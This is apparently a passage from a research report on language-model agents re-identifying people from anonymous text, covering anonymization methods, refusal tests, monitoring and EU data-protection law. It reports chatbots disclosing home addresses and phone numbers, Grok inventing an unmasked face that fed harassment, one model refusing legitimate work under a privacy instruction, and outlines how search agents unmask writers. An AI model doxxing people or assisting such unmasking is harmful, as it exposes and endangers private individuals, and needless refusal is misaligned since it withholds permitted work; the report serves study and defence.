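No test with 5,000 unmatched queries can measure a rate that low. A single wrong name among them would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%, so the result implies there were none at that cut-off. But even with a true error rate of six in 10,000, about one such test in 20 would produce no errors. At that rate, precision would be only about 1.5% if one query in 10,000 had a match, but still about 85% if one in ten did. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that a strict cut-off works when a tenth of the targets have a match, but weak evidence that it works when matches are much rarer.

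### The harm from a wrong name

Agents that answer wrongly often name a real person. Wen and Li examined cases in which an agent's search results included the right person. Agents answered correctly in 91.2% of these cases. In 81.6% of the remaining cases, they named a specific other person instead of giving a general description or no name. They therefore named the wrong person in roughly 7% of all cases where the right person appeared in the results.

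The person wrongly named may have a similar job, live in the same area or have worked on a related project, since such details led the agent to them. These similarities can also convince whoever checks the answer. Someone who wrongly believes that a colleague wrote an anonymous complaint may retaliate against the colleague, who may never learn why. (Some false identifications may also lead to complaints that resemble defamation claims.)

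Even at high precision, an attacker with many targets will misidentify many people. An attacker who names 10,000 forum users at 90% precision links about 1,000 of the accounts to the wrong people, including any posts about health, politics or sex.

### Documented cases

There is little public evidence of language models re-identifying private people outside research. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, chatbots gave out contact details or helped spread a false identification. None involved a chatbot correctly naming a private person from an anonymous text.

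The evidence is strongest for chatbots that give out addresses when the user already has a name. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) describes how the technology site Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. Given the names of 33 private people, Grok returned current home addresses for ten, old addresses for seven and work addresses for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often with similar names. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

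An attacker who had just obtained a name could use such a chatbot to find the person's home, or the home of someone else with a similar name, though this is not re-identification. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, connects the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) lists the disclosures as an incident. Sherman relies on Futurism's test, and the OECD entry describes much the same findings, so the three sources are not independent evidence.

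Wilkins describes a related case in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*. Grok appeared to give a media personality's home address after he posted a picture of his front lawn. The lawn's owner was already known, and a celebrity's address is often easier to find than a private person's, so the case is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary people.

Chatbots have also given out private phone numbers by mistake. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where he could trace the source, it was usually Google's Gemini Flash and once ChatGPT. One woman sent him a question about an intimate medical treatment, and he could see her name and photograph.

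The cause of the disclosure is unknown. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google suggested the model had made the number up. One researcher thought the number might once have appeared on business pages in the training data, while another pointed out that models do not generate digits at random and may repeat some combinations. Either way, the chatbots did not connect the number to the engineer's name.

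Gizmodo (2026) mentions a similar case, first reported by MIT Technology Review, in which a software developer in Israel began to receive customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Gizmodo's reporter also found that ChatGPT would give out his own address and phone number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) confirms that the lab's researchers are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Their work may provide better evidence than single cases.

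The clearest harm from a false identification followed a fatal shooting by a masked US immigration agent in Minneapolis in January 2026. Users on X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a picture, and it generated a face, although a model can only invent the features a mask hides. PolitiFact rated as false the claim that such images showed the agent, and MPR News (2026) reported that experts had warned that AI cannot "unmask" people.

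The picture spread together with a name. According to Briefly's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, a summary of the reporting, at least two unrelated men with that name or a similar one faced harassment. The AI Incident Database's *X image generation* page also lists the case as reported misidentification and harassment. Grok supplied the face, but the reports do not establish that it supplied the name, so people on social media may have connected the two themselves.

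These cases are too few, and too dependent on what reporters happened to hear about, to establish a rate of harm. Successful re-identifications are probably even harder to count, because someone who unmasks a forum user has no reason to tell that user how they did it. The engineer, by contrast, learned where his callers had found his number because one of them sent him a screenshot.

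## Removing identifying details from text before release

An organisation that wants to publish interviews, court rulings or patient notes can edit them first. The usual method is named-entity masking, in which a program finds names, places, organisations, dates and similar items and replaces each with a label. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) call this de-identification in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*. They define anonymization as also requiring the removal or masking of any combination of details that points to one person.

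No list of categories can cover every quasi-identifier, because almost any detail can be one, including someone's appearance or number of convictions. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no rule can fully specify what to remove from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on the context. Masking can also remove too much, since a program that masks every date will delete many that would not help identify the person.

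### One sentence, four edits

Suppose the optician says in an interview, "I've fitted glasses at Marlow's in Leeds since 2019, and on Thursdays I sing in a choir that only does sea shanties." An editor could treat this sentence in several ways.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Masking | I've fitted glasses at ORGANISATION in PLACE since DATE, and on DATE I sing in a choir that only does sea shanties. |
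| Masking and paraphrase | My job at ORGANISATION in PLACE since DATE has been fitting spectacles, and one evening a week I sing nothing but sailors' work songs. |
| Generalisation | I've worked in a shop for several years, and I sing in my spare time. |
| False substitution | I've repaired watches at Dunn's in Bristol since 2016, and on Mondays I sing in a choir that only does carols. |

Masking a person's employer and city can leave other identifying details in the text. If the text still describes an optician who sings in a choir that performs only sea shanties, a language model agent could search the member lists of the few such choirs for an optician. Paraphrasing the text doesn't prevent this because it keeps the same facts.

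Generalising the details prevents re-identification, but it makes the sentence useless to anyone studying opticians. Replacing them with false ones keeps the text readable and points the attacker to the wrong city, but readers can no longer trust the facts. The false details must also be consistent throughout the interview. If the optician is changed to a watch repairer in one passage, a later complaint about varifocals would expose the change.

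### The same edits against searching agents

Wen and Li tested edits of this kind on 143 of their invented interviews. Accuracy on the unedited text is so high because at least one model had already solved each of these interviews.

| Treatment | Mean accuracy | Best configuration | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Masking | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 48.4% | 72.7% | 0.91% |
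| Masking and paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |
| False details | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |

Masking changed very little because the interviews contained few named entities. People were identified from ordinary phrasing, such as a description of a role together with a project and a time period.

Wen and Li report that at least one attacking model still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after masking. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so if the combined figure is right, no other model identified anyone Kimi K3 missed. With false details, the models together identified 69% of the people, while the best one alone identified 57%. The combined figure for masking may therefore be higher than 85.3%.

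The researchers gave a model records of what earlier attackers had searched for and found, and it marked the phrases that had identified each person. Wen and Li trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to mark such phrases without access to those records. On the 143 test interviews, 77% of the text it marked matched the first model's markings, up from 20% before training, but it found only about half of what the first model had marked. Removing the text it marked worked much better than masking, but also deleted about six times as much text. The test did not include removing the same amount at random, so part of the gain may come from deleting more.

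The false details protected 44 of the 143 people from every attacker. They failed when an unedited passage still contained the true fact. Several reasoning models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. The edits relied on a list of true facts about each person, which a data holder may not have. Even when false details work, they can lead an attacker to an unrelated person.

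### Rewriting until an attack fails

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence based on trait inference, called adversarial anonymization. One model tries to infer traits such as age, job and location from a text and explains which clues it used. A second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The models repeat these steps on the edited text until the first can no longer infer the traits or they reach a set number of rounds.

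For 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial Azure tool masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymization. GPT-4 protected the text less well after five rounds without the attacker's explanations than after two rounds with them.

The remaining accuracy of 41.6% can include correct guesses from base rates, as when GPT-4 inferred that someone was a woman because the topic was lipstick, so it is not the share of traits that the text still states. The method worked best on the details that most narrow the anonymity set. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer 46.1% of the labelled countries but only 1.3% of the cities.

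The text loses some meaning with each round. In one study, 50 participants rated how much of the original meaning remained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Azure's masking scored 0.47, and participants also found the masked text much harder to read. Each round with GPT-4 cost less than $0.035 per comment.

*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) adds a model that checks whether the text still serves a stated purpose, such as sorting people by occupation. Its method, RUPTA, puts privacy first and restores useful detail only once the attack fails. On celebrity biographies, the attacker still succeeded about 53% of the time after either RUPTA or adversarial anonymization, but a program that sorted the texts by occupation was right for 96% of RUPTA's texts and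 92% of those from adversarial anonymization. On Reddit profiles, the program was right 58% of the time before editing, 36% after RUPTA and 21% after adversarial anonymization. The data holder has to know in advance what readers will need, and in these tests they needed the occupation, which is itself a quasi-identifier.

IncogniText plants clues to a false trait instead of removing clues to the true one. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), in *IncogniText*, report that it cut an attacker's accuracy on invented conversations from 71.2% to 7.2%, while their own run of adversarial anonymization cut it to 43.2%. A model judging the quality of the edited text gave IncogniText 92.2 out of 100 and adversarial anonymization 98.8, mainly because it counted the planted clues as errors. The 7.2% result also depends on the attacker believing the text. For a trait with two values, an attacker who knew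 that the writer had used IncogniText could reverse the answer.

### A method built against web search

Those three methods rewrite text to defeat a model that cannot search the web. In May 2026 Li and colleagues presented AURA, which they designed against agents that can. It works as follows:

1. A model with web search looks for details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard traits such as age and job.
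2. A rewriting loop like that of Staab and colleagues marks the passages that reveal any of these details.
3. Another model writes several alternative replacements for the marked passages and leaves the rest of the text alone.
4. The program discards versions that are still too specific, then picks the one that reveals least. If versions tie, it takes the one that loses less meaning.

The researchers tested AURA on the 53 real Anthropic interviews they had judged traceable. The table shows how many of the 53 each attacker still identified. "Information kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs that a model could still recover. Each pair combines a fact about a speaker with something the speaker said, because interview researchers need to know what kind of person holds which view.

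| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One detailed request to rewrite | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short request to rewrite | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an open model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |
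| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking program, left 49 to 75% of the speakers identifiable. Wen and Li's average with the same program was 62%, so the results for real and invented interviews are similar. The detailed request protected people less than the short one, probably because it also specified what to preserve.

AURA's privacy advantage seems to come from its first step. When AURA used only the eight standard traits and the same model as adversarial anonymization, the attackers identified 10.7 people on average, compared with 11 for adversarial anonymization. With 53 interviews, the difference between 7 and 12 people identified for GPT-5.4-mini could be chance, but AURA did better against all three attackers. AURA does not guarantee protection against a stronger attacker.

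### Measuring what an attacker can still infer

Pilán and colleagues' benchmark consists of 1,268 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators decided which phrases an editor would have to mask to conceal a particular person's identity. A program gets credit for hiding a detail only if it masks every mention of that detail, and the benchmark scores direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers separately. It also estimates how much information the masking removes.

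This approach measures which phrases were removed, but a reader may still be able to infer the same fact from what is left. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are now 25. A program that masks only one of these statements has hidden half the marked text, but the other still reveals the writer's age.

Oh and colleagues measured the difference on 144 of these judgments. A masking program trained for the benchmark hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the details about the people in the judgments, so the protection rate was 33%. If the original reveals *Oᵢ* details about person *i*, and an attacker can still infer *Aᵢ* of them, the collective protection rate is

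1 − ∑ᵢ *Aᵢ* / ∑ᵢ *Oᵢ*

A second score is the average of each person's protection rate. Suppose an attacker can still infer two of eight details about an applicant and both details about a witness. The collective protection rate is 60%, but the average is 37.5% because the witness has no protection.

Adversarial anonymization tries to protect one chosen person, and in the court judgments it often left other people more exposed than that person. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, the method protected 47% of the applicants' details but only 36% of everyone's. On short online posts, it protected up to 87% of everyone's details. These scores count a passport number and a person's sex equally, so they don't measure how often people could be re-identified.

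*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who knows three facts about someone and wants to find that person's record. The attack picks the edited record that best matches the facts, and a model then compares that record with the original. On patient descriptions, the attack found the right record 92% of the time before editing, 79% after Azure's masking and 54% after adversarial anonymization.

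The study's best-known figure is that 74% of the information was still available after Azure's masking. The figure for unedited records was 85%, so masking removed only 11 percentage points. But the descriptions come from medical exam questions, which probably contain few names to mask, and much of what remained is medical content that a researcher would want to keep. The stronger result is that a common measure based on shared words gave the unedited records a privacy score of 0.71 out of 1, and the masked ones 0.73.

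### A statistical guarantee about the anonymity set

All these scores describe documents that researchers have already tested. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, offer a guarantee for new ones. Their audit needs *n* documents whose subjects the auditor knows, and an attack that spreads probability over a list of candidates. For each document, the audit goes down the list from the most likely candidate and adds up the probabilities until it reaches the right person. It then sorts the *n* totals and takes as its cut-off the one in position

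⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate the auditor will accept. With 99 documents and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest total. For a new document, the audit works out the same kind of total for every candidate and keeps those at or below the cut-off. This set *C* contains the true person *Y* with a guaranteed probability:

Pr(*Y* ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − α

This holds because a new document of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so 95% of the time its total falls in the lowest 95 of 100 places. The size of the set is a cautious estimate of the size of the anonymity set that the attack leaves. A data holder could, for example, further edit any document whose set has fewer than 20 people.

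The guarantee holds on average over documents, and only if the right person is on the list and the new documents and attack are of the same kind as those used in calibration. If the list omits the right person in a share ρ of cases, the guarantee falls to (1 − ρ)(1 − α). Huang and colleagues calibrated an attack with ten blog posts by each candidate, then ran it with only one. The sets contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%.

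The result also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. For a more thoroughly masked version of the court judgments, the typical set contained all 1,268 cases when the attacker had only basic data about each one. It shrank to four when the attacker had keywords from the cases, and to one with their full text. The attack in this test mainly compared wording, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can search the open web without a fixed list of candidates.

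### Why differentially private rewriting damages text

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, whatever the attacker knows, and a smaller ε makes the limit tighter. A model can learn general patterns without depending much on any one record because it trains on a huge number of them. When a single text is rewritten, the text itself is the record. A small ε then requires "I fit glasses in Leeds" and "I teach chemistry in Oslo" to have almost the same chance of producing any given output, so the output cannot reveal much about either original.

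A larger ε preserves more of the text but weakens the privacy guarantee. The method that Li and colleagues tested adds randomness to each word separately. At ε = 10, the original word can change the probability of its replacement by a factor of up to about 22,000. Even with this weak limit, the rewritten interviews kept none of the paired facts. At ε = 140 they kept 59.3%, but the maximum factor has 61 digits. Frikha and colleagues found a similarly sharp change with another method. At ε = 1,000 the texts lost their meaning. At ε = 2,500 they hardly changed, so the attacker's accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 71.2% for the originals.

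A data holder can instead train a model on all the records with differential privacy and publish new records that the model generates. Xin and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and patient descriptions, then had another model answer exam questions about the patients. It answered 61% correctly with records from ordinary training, 42% with records from private training, and 44% with no patient description. One generated record was contradictory, describing a patient with no abnormalities on examination but with a tender back and a growth in the abdomen. Weakening the privacy guarantee by raising ε from 3 to 1,024 hardly improved the score. A newer model than GPT-2 might write more coherent records.

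### The dispute over Anthropic's interviews

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December 2025, one day after the company published its 1,250 interviews, and included examples of the publications the agent had found. Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the interviews or at least hide them temporarily. Li also asked the company to tell participants about the risk and ask for their consent again.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts. It had also advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the removal of details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then changed the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. As of 8 January 2026, it had taken no further action.

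According to Anthropic, participants had agreed to more exposure than they got, and adults may choose to speak in public. Li objects that the company has not disclosed the full consent process. The script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which could easily suggest anonymity. But Li's matches came from the interviews with scientists, so this line does not show what Anthropic told the scientists.

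The advice not to share identifying information also works only if people can recognise it. The scientists gave the details that led the agent to their publications just by answering the AI interviewer's questions about their research. Some participants criticised colleagues, doubted their own skills or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. They may have accepted that strangers would read these remarks but not expected anyone to attach their names to them.

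Withdrawing the text would not have recalled copies people had already downloaded, as AOL found in 2006. Asking participants for consent again would have told them about a risk they may not have known they were taking. In 2026 Li and colleagues recommended that data holders tell participants about any remaining risk and test the edited text against several attackers before release. Wen and Li later told Anthropic about their own matches from the full set of interviews.

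## Refusals, monitoring and limits on data access

Editing a text before release doesn't protect posts that are already public. For those, developers can forbid re-identification, train their models to refuse it and monitor for attempts. Websites can also make posts harder to collect in bulk.

### What a developer forbids

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits identifying people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them, in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Other clauses ban tracking people's online activities without their consent and collecting non-public contact details without permission. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

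The ban on unmasking therefore depends on the user's purpose. Under the current clause, someone who is only curious about who wrote a forum post may not be breaking the rule, although the answer could still expose the writer. An earlier Anthropic policy barred businesses from gathering information on someone in order to "track, target or report on their identity", and that wording did not mention harm.

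Anthropic exempts journalism, content moderation, authorised security research, and legal research by courts and law enforcement, unless they serve a prohibited purpose. It also exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. Some government customers can negotiate different restrictions if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The exception for governments matters because Lermen and colleagues list governments that want to unmask dissidents and journalists among the likely users of these methods.

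### How often models refuse

Models rarely refuse to name the author of a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still on fewer than 2% of texts when used through the programming interface (API). Both models also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", mostly for lack of evidence. Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

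Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding client, compared with 14 (1%) through the API. To examine the gap, the researchers ran 500 Reddit comments and 500 published peer reviews through both routes. They replaced the client's standing instructions with their own and switched off its tools, so neither explains the difference, and they suggest no other cause. The table shows the results for the study's usual request.

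| Texts and route | Refused | Named someone | Named the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, API | 16 | 480 | 181 |
| Reddit comments, coding client | 199 | 291 | 145 |
| Peer reviews, API | 14 | 442 | 134 |
| Peer reviews, coding client | 268 | 184 | 97 |

In the remaining cases, either Fable 5.2 answered that it could not identify the writer or a filter blocked the request. Both samples include extra texts by writers the model identifies easily, so the success rates are higher than in the main tests.

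The coding client reduced wrong names much more than correct ones. On Reddit, correct names fell by a fifth, from 181 to 145, while wrong names fell by half, from 299 to 146. For the reviews, correct names fell by 28% and wrong names by 72%. A model that refuses 40% of requests may therefore still identify most of the people it would have identified without refusals.

Refusing worked partly like abstention. Fable 5.2's most common reason for refusing was that a wrong name could harm someone, a reason it gave in 185 of the 199 Reddit refusals. Such refusals spare people who would have been wrongly named, but they also make the remaining names more reliable. For reviews, 53% of the names given through the client were right, compared with 30% through the API.

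Models refused even less in the tests by Ko and colleagues, where the task was to match customers with anonymous records. When the request singled out one customer, Claude 4.5 refused none of the 60 cases and GPT-5 refused seven, five of which involved locations and times. The researchers suspect that GPT-5's training led it to treat tracing someone's movements as surveillance but comparing purchases as routine work. No model refused an ordinary analysis, though Claude 4.5 often identified someone while doing one.

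### Instructions to protect privacy

A company that builds a product on a model can give the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone but kept the request for a name in the task. Across 12 configurations and 143 invented interviews, mean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of their text edits produced.

The instruction's effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro each named over 95% of the people without the instruction and none with it. Kimi K3 fell from 97.2% to 7.0%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still named 50.3%. Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people with the instruction (47.6%) than without it (42.7%).

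Withholding a name did not always protect the person. The models withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 answers. In 37% of those 989, the name had already appeared in the search results, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. In one case, the model ran eight searches, two of which included the person's name, and then returned an empty list. In another, the answer left out the name but gave the person's field, position and two employers, which would probably be enough to find the name.

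Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored zero, but Terra protected people much better. The name appeared in Gemini's search results for 62% of the interviews and in Terra's for 18%. Gemini described the person in nearly every answer, while Terra usually returned nothing. Anyone with access to an agent's search log could read a name that its answer leaves out, so Wen and Li argue that privacy tests should cover the searches as well as the answer. A less precise answer can protect the location of a photograph, but a detailed description without a name is what an attacker starts from.

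Ko and colleagues tested a stricter instruction, which told models not to link records and to offer group statistics instead. The table shows how often the models identified the right person before and after, and how well they completed the task, scored from 0 to 1.

| Request | GPT-5, identified | GPT-5, task score | Claude 4.5, identified | Claude 4.5, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
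| Find anyone in both tables | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a particular customer | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The third model, o4-mini, still found the particular customer 20% of the time. Claude 4.5's task score for the same request fell the most, by more than half, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the work. GPT-5 stopped identifying people almost as completely as Claude 4.5, but its score fell by only 0.05, so most of Claude 4.5's drop seems avoidable.

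These instructions suit a company that wants to avoid identifying its customers by accident, but they don't protect against someone who wants to identify a person and writes the instructions themselves.

### Why intent is hard to judge

In one request that Ko and colleagues used, a shop suspects a customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings. The shop asks the model to find that customer in the anonymous records, which may be a reasonable fraud investigation. But a shop that wanted to punish a customer for a bad review could ask for the same comparison of the same two files and give the same explanation.

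Other requests may not mention identification. The matching program that Lermen and colleagues built summarises profiles, searches for similar ones and ranks the results. Recruiters do much the same when they compare CVs with a job description. The researchers are therefore pessimistic about developers' ability to detect and block such attacks. Researchers have also got around models' safeguards in published re-identification experiments.

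Desai and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that developers could make models refuse more often, and cite Fable 5.2's behaviour in the coding client as evidence that this is already possible. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

The two groups studied different attacks, which explains much of the disagreement. A user who pastes in a text and asks who wrote it has stated their aim, so a model can recognise the request and decline. Higher refusal rates could therefore stop a manager from casually checking who wrote an anonymous complaint. They would be much less effective against someone who builds a program from steps that each look harmless.

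Refusing every re-identification request would also block legitimate work. A journalist may need to know whether several anonymous accounts belong to one campaign, and a moderator may suspect that a banned user has returned. Data holders who want to test their redactions before release need models that will attempt re-identification. GPT-4's privacy training may already have weakened the Swiss court's test.

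A model could refuse re-identification requests from everyone except verified users. Anthropic already lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could cover newsrooms and organisations that test their own data for re-identification risks, although someone would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

### Monitoring accounts

A provider can look for patterns across many requests. A question about one forum post may come from curiosity, but an account that submits 10,000 forum profiles for matching is harder to explain that way. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn users, slow their access or suspend them. It also blocks some outputs in real time, though it says a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

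False alarms limit what monitoring can do. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt at re-identification, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 real attempts and 9,999 other conversations, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real. Judging whole accounts rather than single conversations works better against bulk attacks, because repeated attempts provide more evidence, but a stalker with a single target leaves hardly any pattern to find.

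Monitoring itself intrudes on users' privacy, because the provider has to examine their conversations. Some users may be whistleblowers checking whether their own writing would identify them.

### Limits on collecting posts

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can request user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures, but if a site allowed each visitor to read 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need 89 days to collect the 89,000 accounts in their Hacker News test and nearly three years to collect a million.

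The same limit would not protect a person whom an attacker has already singled out. The attacker would need only that person's posts, which fit easily within the daily allowance, and could then have an agent search the rest of the web for a name. Rate limits therefore make mass re-identification slower and more expensive but barely affect targeted attacks.

Limits on data access also do not protect posts that others have already copied. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 can name the users behind some Reddit comments from memory alone. Deleting old posts would not remove this knowledge from the model's weights; that would require unlearning.

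### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor the people who run the model on their own computers or suspend their access. Wen and Li warn that a provider's safeguards may not remain in place when others run the model. For example, the drop in Kimi K3's accuracy depended on an instruction that anyone running this open model could leave out.

Search companies still have some control over agents built on open models, because these agents name far fewer people without web search. A search company could limit or monitor automated queries, but like a model provider, it would have difficulty recognizing attempts to identify someone, since a search for opticians who sing in choirs looks harmless.

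Developers' refusals matter more when a model names an author from memory. The only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was much less accurate than Fable 5.2. While open-weight models remain that far behind, an attacker who wants the best results has to use a model whose developer can refuse the request.

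## What the law says about anonymity and unmasking

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so an organisation that holds interviews or forum posts has a strong reason to call them anonymous. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of removing identities as legal rather than technical. Legal systems differ on how much detail a text must lose to count as anonymous, but most of their tests depend on how hard it would be to work out who the text is about.

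### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable indirectly, through factors specific to their economic, cultural or social identity. The optician's job and choir are such factors, so a text that mentions them can be personal data even without a name.

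Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, whether someone is identifiable depends only on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the holder of the data or by another person. That assessment must consider objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted an earlier version of this rule in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). German government websites logged their visitors' IP addresses, and only a visitor's internet provider could tell who was behind an address. The Court held that the addresses were still personal data for the website operator if the operator had a legal way to get the provider's information, for instance after a cyberattack. SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary on the case, quotes the Court's exception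 that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant".

A 2024 case concerned a description much like those in the re-identification experiments. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release accusing a scientist of misusing a research grant. It left out her name but gave her sex, nationality and profession, the size of the grant, the agency that awarded it and a relative's place of work. A journalist worked out who she was and named her online. A lower court ruled that the press release did not identify her, because the journalist was a specialist with outside knowledge.

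The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* overturned that decision. The Court reasoned that indirect identification always requires extra information, and that it doesn't matter who has it. People in the same field could have recognised her from the description. A stranger could have read through about 70 project descriptions on the funder's website and run a few more searches, which the Court did not consider a disproportionate effort. She did not have to prove that anyone had done this. An agent with web search follows much the same procedure without a person having to read the descriptions.

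In October 2025 the lower court ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000 (Wahl, 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). The award covered both the data protection breach and the press release's presentation of her as guilty before any trial. National courts later found her innocent.

### Whether the answer depends on who holds the text

The next major ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The Board had asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

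The Court of Justice (2025) held in September 2025 that an opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that it relates to its author without further analysis. That would cover most forum posts. The Court also held that coded comments can be personal data for the body that has the key but anonymous for a recipient that does not. However, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collector's position at the time of collection, so it applied in this case whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify the commenters. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

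On the second point, the Court of Justice required that the recipient be unable to identify the author by other means, including "cross-checking with other factors". Withholding the key meets this condition for a free-text comment that states only a view on compensation, but it may not if the writer describes their job, their town and how they came to own the shares, because an agent could search for those facts.

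Lawyers call an approach relative if it allows the same data to be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. European Law Blog (2024) read the press-release ruling and another judgment as limiting that approach, while Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, concluded that the 2025 ruling had confirmed it. The press-release ruling and the 2025 ruling are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The anti-fraud office wrote for the public, so the Court had to consider what any reader, including an investigative journalist, might find out, whereas Deloitte was a single recipient. For anything on the open web, the relative approach therefore leads to almost the same result as asking whether anyone could identify the person. The dispute matters mainly for data that one organisation passes privately to another.

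The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted the relative approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), which update an opinion from 2014. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Under the guidelines, data is safely anonymous if no combination of details in it is unique to one person, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fails one of these three criteria may still be anonymous, but the holder has to examine whether someone could single a person out. Long interviews will nearly always fail the first criterion because no two people tell the same story, so whether free text is anonymous depends on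 that examination.

Several of the Board's other positions make it harder to call such texts anonymous. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. A recipient who lacks the skill to identify people counts as able to identify them if they could easily hire someone with that skill. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. If better technology increases the risk of identification, data that was once anonymous becomes personal again, and its holder is accountable for what happens to it.

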